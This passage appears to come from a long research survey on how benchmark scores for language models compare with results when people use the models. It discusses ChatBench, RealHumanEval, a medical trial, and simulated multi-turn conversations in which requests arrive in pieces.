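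Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four whose members differ in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

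The stricter measure builds on passᵏ, the probability that all of k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

passᵏ = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.97 and k = 4, passᵏ is about 0.89 and pass@k is almost exactly 1. Most of the drop to 85.8% could therefore happen even if wording had no effect. The result is better evidence of occasional random failure than of sensitivity to phrasing, especially since the variants change more than the phrasing.

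The failure rate isn't typical of easy tasks either. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for most coding. But small chances of error add up in any work with several steps. If a developer needs four things done correctly and each has a 97% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong about 11% of the time.

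### Better wording or more information

Wang and colleagues also tested more elaborate methods, which help separate the effect of wording from the effect of new information. In one, AgentCoder, the model writes code and tests, a program runs the tests, and the model revises the code based on the results. GPT-4o solved 96.3% of HumanEval this way, compared with 90.4% from the plain prompt. When the team removed the test results and revisions but kept the rest of the method, GPT-4o's score fell to 87.8%. The same change lowered o1-mini's score from 95.1% to 89.6%, also below its plain-prompt result. The elaborate prompting did not help by itself. The improvement came from revising the code using test results, which no first prompt could have contained.

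Most of the experiments in this section deliberately exclude such information. This makes them good at finding scores that depend on format, like the 0% for Java translation, and at showing that strong models usually score only slightly lower without the exemplars and the reasoning instruction. A developer can reasonably expect a strong model to answer a complete, plainly worded question about as well as it answers the benchmark version. But her first message is often incomplete, and rewording a benchmark prompt can't show how well she and the model work out what is missing. Testing that requires human participants, as in ChatBench, which compares few-shot and free-text benchmark scores with the accuracy of users working with the same models.

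## Laboratory studies of people working with models

The basic experiment for measuring how people do with a model gives the same tasks to the model alone, to people alone, and to people who can consult the model. Comparing the model's results with those of people who can consult it tests the level claim, and comparing people's results with and without the model tests the benefit claim. Testing the ranking claim requires several models.

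Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) named this design HALIE in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* and tried it on four models from the GPT-3 era. In one experiment, 342 crowd workers took quizzes drawn from 30 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and could consult a model on half of them. The model received only what the user typed. Users answered 69% correctly with TextDavinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and between 48% and 54% with the other three.

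In some subjects, people did not do better with the models that had higher benchmark scores. On nutrition, TextBabbage, a smaller model, scored worst of the four when it answered alone, but its users tied for the best score. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored best alone and Jumbo worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues note that such cases were in the minority. Each subject had only six questions, so a reversal in one subject is weak evidence about the models.

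More generally, users adapted to the model they had. Some TextBabbage users began including the answer options after noticing that the model gave vague replies without them. A Davinci user found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer, which makes sense for a model trained only to continue text. A benchmark with one fixed prompt doesn't measure this adaptation by users.

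Users were worse at judging how much the model helped. In a second experiment, 350 people solved crosswords with one of the same four models. TextDavinci got the highest helpfulness ratings on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent false answers for help.

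### Programmers with stronger and weaker models

RealHumanEval is the closest match to this design for programming. In its web-based code editor, 243 people, mostly students, had 35 minutes to finish as many Python tasks as they could from a pool of 17. A control group worked without a model, and everyone else had one of seven models, counting chat and autocomplete versions separately.

The models never received the task description. The chat models didn't have access to the code in the editor either, so participants had to explain what they wanted, and they sent an average of 2.7 messages per task. Some tasks were awkward to explain. In one, participants saw a table of numbers and the table it should become, and had to work out the rule for each column (the first becomes a running total, for example).

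People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those using CodeLlama 34B took 64 seconds less, and those using CodeLlama 7B took 10 seconds more. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because they had only 35 minutes.

Among these three models, people worked faster with the ones that scored higher on benchmarks, but a larger gap in scores did not mean a larger speedup. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster than those of CodeLlama 34B (−11.2 to 24.6).

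The intervals are too wide to conclude that benchmark gains stop mattering above some level. The second speedup could be zero or as large as the estimate for the first. The experiment does rule out a simple proportional rule, in which an 85% higher score brings a speedup several times larger than a 19% higher score does. People were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 either, but that comparison is weaker still because the researchers added GPT-4o later, without random assignment.

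The effect on completion time also varied by type of task. Models cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but people with a model took 11.4% longer on algorithmic problems, most of which came from HumanEval. The researchers chose to include some problems that GPT-3.5 couldn't solve, and they describe the evidence on task types as only suggestive. Still, a model may not save the most time on the tasks that most resemble its benchmark.

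Participants' preferences were a poor guide to how fast they worked. They worked faster with CodeLlama 34B than with the 7B model, but accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the 7B model and 15% for GPT-3.5. They also rated the 34B models least helpful. Many complained that the 34B autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and the chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. A developer who chooses the model she finds more pleasant to use could therefore pick the one that saves her less time.

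Only about 25 to 35 people used each model, the average task took six minutes, and all the models are now old. Users would have to explain less of the code to a current coding agent, but they would still have to explain what they want.

### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) also used MMLU, with far more data. It contains 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and 7,336 conversations with two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The main results come from a study of 650 crowd workers, who first answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. About half had to try each of the nine alone before using the chatbot, while the rest used it from the start.

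The researchers scored the models without users in several ways. The few-shot prompt began with "Answer with only a single letter" and showed five examples with single-letter answers. The free-text prompt contained only the question and the options, and GPT-4o extracted the answer from the model's response. Each model answered every question 50 times under each method.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each subject. The column for users with the model covers those who went straight to the chatbot.

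| Model | Subject | Few-shot, letter only | Free text | Users with model | Users alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Elementary math | 74 | 99 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | High school math | 49 | 85 | 70 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | College math | 44 | 73 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | Physics | 96 | 97 | 84 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | Moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 79 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Elementary math | 43 | 88 | 86 | 81 |
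| Llama 3.1 8B | High school math | 30 | 64 | 62 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | College math | 30 | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Physics | 57 | 62 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 72 | 79 |

The few-shot score differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average, and the free-text score by 10. In high school mathematics, GPT-4o's two benchmark scores are 49% and 85%, and its users' accuracy falls between them.

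The 21-point discrepancy is not a result about few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, because the exemplars showed no reasoning and the model had to answer with only a letter. Users' chatbots could write responses of any length. That difference probably explains much of the gap in mathematics, since GPT-4o gained 25 to 36 points on the three mathematics sets when it could answer in free text.

GPT-4o ranked above Llama on both kinds of score, and users also did better with it overall, but its lead was smaller with users than on either score. The gap was 25 points in free text, 9 points with users who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points with users who tried the question first. In an earlier pilot, users did about as well with GPT-4o-mini as with GPT-4o, so the researchers dropped the smaller model from the main study.

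The free-text score also predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly, with a correlation of about 0.45. Noise from the limited number of user answers per question explains little of the shortfall from 1. When Chang and colleagues simulated user answers with the same success rates as the free-text answers and the same sample sizes as the user data, they got correlations between 0.88 and 0.94. The free-text score was even worse at predicting how much users improved over working alone, with a correlation of about 0.26.

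### Whether users add to the model

The benchmark format can change whether people seem to help or hinder the model. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed the ChatBench data and reported that GPT-4o did better with people than alone. Their figures for the models alone, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, match the few-shot letter-only scores averaged over all 396 questions. That format does not allow the model to write out its reasoning. On the same questions, users who went straight to GPT-4o averaged about 78%, which is higher than GPT-4o's letter-only score but lower than the roughly 87% it averaged alone in free text, where it may write out its reasoning.

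The same problem affects the claim that people benefited from a model weaker than themselves. People alone averaged 55.5%, well above Llama's 39% with letter-only answers but below the roughly 64% it reached in free text. Riedl and Weidmann also found that users improved on questions the model couldn't solve alone. If Riedl and Weidmann identified those questions from letter-only answers, Llama or GPT-4o might have solved some of them when allowed to reason.

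Their estimates of benefit don't depend on this choice, because they compare people with and without the model. After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, they estimate that Llama raised accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. A developer could be fairly confident that either model would help with questions like these, but less confident about how much more the stronger one would help.

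Riedl and Weidmann also estimated two abilities for each person, one for answering alone and one for answering with a model. The two were correlated at 0.64 in the group with the best data, so a person who does well alone will often, but not always, do well with a model. They found that people who were good at inferring what information the model had also tended to do better with it. People can differ in their skill at using the same model, so two developers with equal coding ability might get quite different results from it despite its single benchmark score.

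### Missing information and caught errors

Users leave out information that the benchmark would have supplied, so they miss answers the model could have given. But they also improve their results by catching some of the model's mistakes.

In one of the mathematics questions, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the task is to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. The benchmark always includes these four options, but if a user leaves them out when typing the question, it has endless correct answers.

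Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations, and found that only 34% followed the pattern of a benchmark item, in which the user's first real message closely matches the question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. They then looked at over 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o, on its own, had answered it correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. In 43% of these conversations the model never gave a clear answer, in 21% it gave a wrong one, and in 36% it gave the right answer but the user chose another. In 69% of them, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question.

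In the opposite cases, the model got a question right less than 10% of the time in free text, but a user got it right with the model's help. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the user the correct answer, so the user's way of asking may have helped. In about 10%, the model's answer went from wrong or unclear to right during the conversation. In others, the model stayed wrong but the user still chose correctly. Some of these must be lucky guesses, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, but users rejected Llama's wrong answers more often than GPT-4o's.

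That difference helps explain why the gap between the models shrank. GPT-4o makes few mistakes on these questions, so its users have few to catch, and their accuracy can drop a lot if they leave something out. Llama's users catch more mistakes and lose less accuracy through omissions. In the earlier repair formula, the weaker model had a higher d, the probability that the user notices a failure. GPT-4o's users did worse than its free-text score on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while Llama's users did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

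The results for people who attempted each question before using the chatbot measure its benefit directly. After using it, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

ChatBench may exaggerate how much users leave out, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting of the question. They did this partly to stop people from consulting other tools, but they also argue that people with a real question usually have it in their heads, with no text to paste. Both points apply to developers. The developer with the customer list can paste an error message in full, but she can't paste a rule she hasn't thought of yet.

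People may also catch errors differently in code. A crowd worker who doubts an answer about rounding has to rely on her own mathematics, while a developer can run the program. If the developer's tests are good, she'll notice a strong model's failures as reliably as a weak one's, so error-catching need not narrow the gap between the models. We can't infer the size of a coding gap from the 9 points in ChatBench. The participants were also answering someone else's multiple-choice questions for a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, and a developer has a stronger reason to get the details right.

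### Coding tasks that a model fails alone

CentaurEval, the experiment in which people did better with a model that almost never solved the tasks alone, was small. People succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts alone (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 28.2%) and 28 of 90 with Copilot (22.5% to 41.3%). The intervals overlap, but every participant worked in both conditions, so Luo and colleagues could use a paired test, which gave p = 0.007.

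Copilot helped most on the harder tasks. On easy tasks, people succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts alone and 13 of 30 with Copilot. On hard tasks, they succeeded 2 times alone and 7 times with Copilot. The counts are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An attempt succeeded only if the code passed every hidden test, including checks of speed and memory. The average share of tests passed gives a different picture of the model:

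| Condition | Tasks passed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.67% | 19% |
| Model with help on procedural failures only | 2.89% | 30% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 34% |
| People with Copilot | 31.11% | 50% |

With procedural help, the model passed nearly as many tests as people working alone, though it completed far fewer tasks. A benchmark that reports only complete successes would miss most of what such a model can contribute to someone who finishes the work. About half the participants also said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the model suggested, such as another algorithm or library.

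The timing results are harder to trust. Failed attempts counted as 60 minutes, so the drop in average time from 53 to 47 minutes partly reflects the larger number of successes. The averages imply that successful attempts took about 25 minutes without Copilot and 17 with it. Both calculated figures are almost unchanged across easy, medium and hard tasks, which is odd, since harder tasks should take longer.

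Everyone in the joint condition used Claude Sonnet 4, so the experiment can't test whether a better model would have helped more. Luo and colleagues chose from models available in July 2025, and they expect improved agents to solve some of the tasks without people. Current agents might well do so already, which would change how much a person adds.

### Tests outside coding

A medical trial shows that the level claim can fail badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants read descriptions of symptoms, listed possible conditions and decided what kind of care to seek. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9%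 of the time, but their users did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing care. Both users and models contributed to the poor results. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers studied closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and even then users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models date from 2024 and the participants were only imagining symptoms, but a developer reading a confident list of possible causes for a bug faces a similar choice.

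In office work, a better model may improve speed more than quality. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models, or none. Having any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. The models' own output improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the work people produced with them did not. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali suggests that people stop working once the result is good enough. If so, a test that measures only the quality of finished work would hide the advantage of a better model.

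Quality did improve in an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The 2025 experiment found smaller benefits on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart and emailing it. But its participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so this result is weak evidence about coding agents that can run commands themselves.

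*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports another gap between models that closed when people used them. Participants searched for information with models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that could retrieve documents before answering. With users involved, the 8-billion model was as accurate as the 70-billion one, though users found it less reliable. Both were more accurate than the 3-billion model, but users rated them no better in most respects. Similarly, RealHumanEval's participants rated the smaller CodeLlama model more helpful than the larger one, even though they worked faster with the larger one.

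### Few-shot chain-of-thought scores and user results

No study seems to have directly compared few-shot chain-of-thought scores with the results of people using the same models. RealHumanEval used HumanEval and MBPP scores, where any exemplars show code without reasoning. ChatBench's exemplars show only answer letters.

In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also tested each model on questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as their scenarios. They used few-shot prompts with five exemplars but describe no chain of thought. The scores were largely unrelated to how well users did on the matching scenarios, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while user success was below 20%. But one scenario had only six matching questions and another had ten, so chance errors in the scores would have weakened any measured relationship.

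ChatBench's free-text score is probably the best available substitute for a few-shot chain-of-thought score, because the model could write out its reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found that few-shot and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts performed similarly, so adding worked examples might not have changed GPT-4o's free-text scores much. If so, a few-shot chain-of-thought score would have been 7 to 21 points higher than the accuracy of people using GPT-4o in mathematics and physics, and close to the accuracy of people using Llama in elementary and high school mathematics.

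This estimate comes from two models that predate most reasoning models. Longer reasoning could help users if it leads to questions about missing information, but it could also raise the benchmark score without helping people who still leave out the same information. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether the gains from chain of thought and reasoning would reach real users or only widen the gap.

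## Simulated conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

In ChatBench, accuracy fell when users left out part of a question, but they all left out different things, so it's hard to say how much an omission lowers accuracy. Researchers have more control with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part. They can take a complete benchmark question, hold back parts of it, and have the simulated user supply them one message at a time.

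*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models scored 39% lower on average when the same request arrived in pieces rather than all at once. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its models date from that year or earlier.

### Splitting a question

In one GSM8K problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard always gives the goal, here finding how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others each add one fact: he's preparing for a fight with his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.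 A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably give three hours.

A language model drafts the pieces, and a second step checks that nothing important was lost. The team runs the original question ten times, the pieces joined into one message ten times, and the pieces joined in shuffled order ten times. It drops the question if either joined version scores below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers then review the remaining questions by hand.

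GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has access to every piece and the conversation so far, and on each turn it picks the piece that fits best, rewords it lightly and sends it. If the model asks a question, the simulated user can reply with the relevant piece. The model isn't told that more information is coming. A program grades each full answer the model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The model therefore gets several chances at each question, but only one when the whole question comes at once.

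The simulated conversations cover six tasks, with 90 to 120 questions each. The model writes Python functions (from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, LiveCodeBench), solves GSM8K problems, writes database queries, calls software functions such as those of a music player, writes captions for tables, or summarizes documents.

### All the pieces in one message

Models might score lower in conversation because the pieces are casually worded, rather than because they arrive over several turns. To separate the two effects, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The table averages the 15 models' published scores for the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

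| Task | Original question | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| GSM8K problems | 87% | 86% | 60% |
| Database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Function calls | 90% | 89% | 51% |

Across all six tasks, models kept 95.1% of their original score when the facts came as a list in one message, and about 61% when the same facts came over several turns. The first figure is high partly because the team had already removed questions that models answered poorly in list form, but the gap is still large.

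In mathematics, almost all of the loss appears only when the pieces arrive in separate messages. In Python, about 6 of the 21 lost points are also lost when the pieces arrive as a list in one message, so those points come from the rewording.

The list doesn't control for GPT-4o-mini's further rewording during the conversation. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations and judged about 98% valid. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a later paper that Laban co-wrote, found that the simulated user sometimes altered a constraint or dropped a critical detail. Among the tasks that GPT-5-mini failed most often, an automatic check found too little information in the simulated user's messages for 6 of 25 Python tasks, 3 of 23 mathematics problems and none of 25 database queries. The simulated user therefore probably caused part of the measured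 loss in Python.

Splitting a request across several turns doesn't always lower the score. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when it translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it got the whole document at once. Each new message only added sentences to translate, whereas a new requirement for a Python function can mean changing code the model has already written.

### Good runs and bad runs

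Laban and colleagues ran every question ten times in each format, which let them ask whether the models had become unable to solve the questions or just less consistent. They define two measures for each question. Aptitude, A, is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, so it describes a good run. Unreliability, U, is the distance between a good run and a bad one:

A = P₉₀ and U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

They then average both over all questions.

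Their example has ten questions. Given complete questions, a model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its average score is 90, A is 90 and U is 0. In conversation, its average drops to 60. That could happen because it always solves six questions and never solves the other four, in which case A is 60 and U is still 0. Or it could solve each of nine questions in six or seven runs out of ten. Then A stays at 90 because the model solves each of those nine in some runs, and U rises to 90 because it fails each of them in others.

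The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by about 15% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad runs.

The name "aptitude" overstates what this measure shows. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a question the model solves in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude, 100, as one it solves every time. A small loss of aptitude means a good run is usually still possible. As with pass@k, this helps a developer only if she can recognize a bad run and start again.

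### What happened to the ranking

These results count against the level claim. Models that solved an average of 87% of GSM8K problems solved 60% of the same problems in conversation, even with extra attempts. Written reasoning didn't prevent the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their original scores, about the same as the other models.

The published scores support the ranking claim better, at least for code, where the rank correlation between the original Python tasks and the same tasks in pieces is 0.95. But four models scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on the original tasks, and the lowest of those four, GPT-4.1, came first in conversation. In mathematics, where 11 of the 15 models scored between 85% and 97% on the original problems, the correlation was only 0.68. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from eleventh place on the original problems to second in conversation.

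Function calling produced the widest gap between models that had scored almost equally on complete requests. When the request arrived in pieces, Command A fell from 98.5% to 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3%. A developer who chose between them by their scores on complete requests could not have foreseen the 36-point difference.

*SCB* (2026) applied the same design to voice assistants and found a similar reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.0% on the original questions and 55.0% when they arrived in pieces, while GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. Much of that difference came from wording, though. With all the pieces in one message, the two models were almost level, at 80.0% and 81.6%.

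### Why the models go wrong

Laban and colleagues think that models guess missing details, answer too early and then stick with the wrong answer. Their transcripts fit this account. In Python and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, a correct first answer would always count as late, and the late group would score higher even if waiting had no benefit.

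Correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when written over a conversation and 668 when written from the complete request, which suggests that leftovers from earlier versions stay in the code. For the same model and question, the runs with the shortest replies solved 55.3% of Python tasks and those with the longest replies solved 42.5%. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as things the user said. Models also made less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In summaries written on the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, while documents from the second and third turns received 8% each.

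A more direct test is to delete the model's earlier replies and see whether it does better. *Agentic Context Management* reports this test for GPT-5.4 mini on a full set of 107 database tasks. The model solved 94.4% of the tasks when each request came in one complete prompt and 56.1% when it came in pieces. When the request came in pieces but only the user's messages were kept, the model solved 69.2%. Its earlier replies therefore account for about a third of the loss, and the cause of the remaining 25 points is unclear.

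Most of what a model wrote earlier in a conversation seems harmless. The same researchers took 111 passages from models' replies in 30 conversations and reran the final turn with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by 2 points on average, and a minority of passages caused most of the harm.

### Attempts to fix it

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies, mostly on GPT-4o. Across four tasks, the model scored 93.0 when given the original requests and 59.1 when the requests arrived in pieces. Telling it in advance that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask, raised the score to 60.2. Having the user repeat all the earlier pieces in every message raised it to 65.3. With the randomness of the model's output set to the minimum, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can send the conversation in another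 direction.

Sending fewer, larger pieces didn't help much either. On 31 complex requests, GPT-4o's bad runs scored 81 when the whole request came at once, 38 when it was split in two and 19 when it was split in eight. A user who adds just one forgotten requirement after the first message may therefore get much less reliable answers.

The researchers advise users to ask the model to collect all the requirements, then start a new conversation with them in one message. Models scored high when they received the requirements as a list in one message, which suggests that this would work. It would help the developer with the customer list only after she had noticed the married couple.

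Software can do something similar automatically. In *Agentic Context Management*, a second model reads only the user's messages, writes a single specification from them and replaces the old conversation with it. GPT-5.4 mini's database score rose from 56.1% to 75.7%, and its Python score from 83.0% to 92.0%. But the method didn't improve results in a customer-service test where the model had to use diagnostic tools. There, three models completed 68% to 79% of tasks with their full history and none without their own messages, which held the tool results. A coding agent's history also contains the files it has read and the tests it has run, so deleting it could do more harm than good.

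Training may work better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to answer in conversation as they would if they had received the complete request at once, and says this can largely solve the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) rewards models for not answering when they lack information, and also reports large improvements.

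### Is the simulated user to blame?

The simulated user never has to say that an answer is wrong. It can't run the code or give up and start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues occasionally saw it correct the model, but its instructions didn't encourage this.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this passivity explains the result. If a user gets a wrong answer and just adds another fact, a model may reasonably treat that as approval of its work so far. They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because no model can recover information that the user hasn't given. They add a second model that rewrites the conversation as a complete instruction, using lessons from past failures to interpret what this user tends to mean.

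Missing information explains a wrong first guess better than a wrong final answer, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece if the model keeps failing, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message.

One of Laban and colleagues' remedies partly tests the point about approval. After giving the last piece of the request, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every requirement again. This correction and reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. But the model scored 90.9 when it saw the list without the earlier conversation, and the user's passivity can't explain that remaining gap of about 14 points.

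Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations would go worse than their simulations, because real users may change their minds, misunderstand a term or never supply every detail. But a real developer can paste in an error message, which the simulated user can't do. The 39% figure is best read as the drop in performance when a request arrives in pieces, not as a forecast for a developer's own sessions.

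The loss is also getting smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. GPT-5.4 mini lost much more on database queries, 38 points, but it is a small model, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

### Asking for what is missing

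A model that detects a gap in what the user has told it can request clarification instead of guessing, and some models already do so often. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeats the design with models that can look up documents. In those conversations, 40.7% of the models' turns were requests for clarification and 44.2% were attempts to answer.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents incomplete versions of GitHub issues. According to Laban and colleagues' summary, the agents fixed more issues when they could get the missing information by asking, but had trouble detecting that something was missing.

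HiL-Bench tests that skill more systematically. It adds human-checked gaps to the descriptions of tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026) used 100 of its tasks, which contain 353 gaps. Some gaps are missing facts, such as what should happen when a payment fails. Others are statements with several plausible meanings, or requirements that contradict each other. No one can safely guess the answers, and the benchmark stores the correct ones.

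Le and colleagues had three models play a developer who rewrites the faulty description for a coding agent and fixes any problems. In one condition, the simulated developer worked alone. In another, a second model read the finished description and asked questions. If a question was about one of the gaps and the developer accepted it, the program revealed the stored answer.

The Interactive Prompting Assistant asks its questions earlier, while the developer is still writing. A small network that uses little compute follows the text word by word and decides whether to wait, monitor a possible problem or call a larger model. The larger model then decides whether a question is worthwhile. When a question is accepted, the simulated developer revises the text so far and writes the rest again from that point.

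The table gives the share of gaps that the final description addressed.

| Simulated developer | No questions | Questions while writing | Questions afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.6% | 37.1% | 62.6% | 75.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23.5% | 29.2% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.2% | 52.4% | 71.6% | 78.2% |

Working alone, each of the three models dealt with less than a third of the gaps. Questions about the finished description brought most of the improvement, and earlier questions added 4.5 to 13 points. The early questions were much better at getting the developer to supply a missing fact than at getting an ambiguity or contradiction fixed.

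These percentages include any visible attempt to deal with a gap, even a wrong one, and they are based on the description, not on code written from it. The simulated developers also accepted 94% to 99% of the assistant's questions. A person in a hurry would probably dismiss more of them and might not know the answers to some of the rest.

### Puzzles that require questions

Yue and colleagues, whose web-page test allowed one yes/no question per round, use 46 situation puzzles to isolate the skill of asking the right question. Each puzzle is a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. The model has 20 rounds, and in each it can either ask a yes/no question or propose an explanation, to which a second model that knows the answer replies.

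All six models scored 0% when they had to explain the story without asking anything, largely because the team chose puzzles that the story alone doesn't settle. When they could ask questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3-Max 4.3%, differences that the version without questions couldn't show. Gemini solved 17.4% of the puzzles with 5 rounds and 30.4% with 20, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max hardly improved. The invented models A and B from the repair formula similarly differed in how much they gained from each extra turn.

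The models' ranking changed again in mathematics. On 52 very hard problems, the models could ask whether an intermediate step was correct before they submitted an answer. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% and GPT-5 mini 73.1%, while Gemini, the best at the puzzles, reached at most 69.2%, whichever judge model the team used. The problem sets are small, but the results give little reason to think that skill at asking questions carries over from one kind of task to another.

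Yue and colleagues also compared these conversations with independent attempts that used about the same amount of text. The independent attempts scored roughly 20% to 50% lower, which they take as a sign that repeated sampling underestimates what models can do. However, the judge had the full solution, so every yes or no gave the model information it didn't have in the independent attempts. A developer with good tests can provide some of that information, but she rarely has a finished solution to check each step against.

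## Simulated feedback, correction of errors, and how realistic the simulated user is

In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user supplied missing facts but hardly ever told the model that its code was wrong. A developer who runs the code can point out such errors. How much this helps depends on the probability that the model fixes an error once the user has noticed it, which is r in the earlier repair formula.

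Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring r in *When Benchmarks Talk*. They removed most of the detail from programming questions, had a simulated user comment on each attempt, and compared ten models' results with their scores on the full questions.

### Feedback on a one-sentence question

The questions came from three benchmarks: 400 programming puzzles from APPS, 70 from LiveCodeBench, and 75 tasks from ClassEval, in which the model fills in the functions of a Python class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortened each puzzle and each ClassEval function description to one sentence. One APPS puzzle asks how long an airline passenger in a given seat waits for lunch. The full version explains how fast the two flight attendants work and in what order they serve the rows and the seats in each row. The short version leaves out the order, so a model can only guess.

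The model writes a program from the short question, and Sonnet, now playing the user, comments on it. The model then gets the short question, its latest program and the latest comment, and tries again, for up to five rounds. The simulated user can see the full question and a correct solution but is told not to reveal the solution. Its feedback is a sentence, a paragraph, "code feedback" that quotes faulty lines and suggests replacements, or a "query rephrasing" that fits more useful detail into a question of about the same length.

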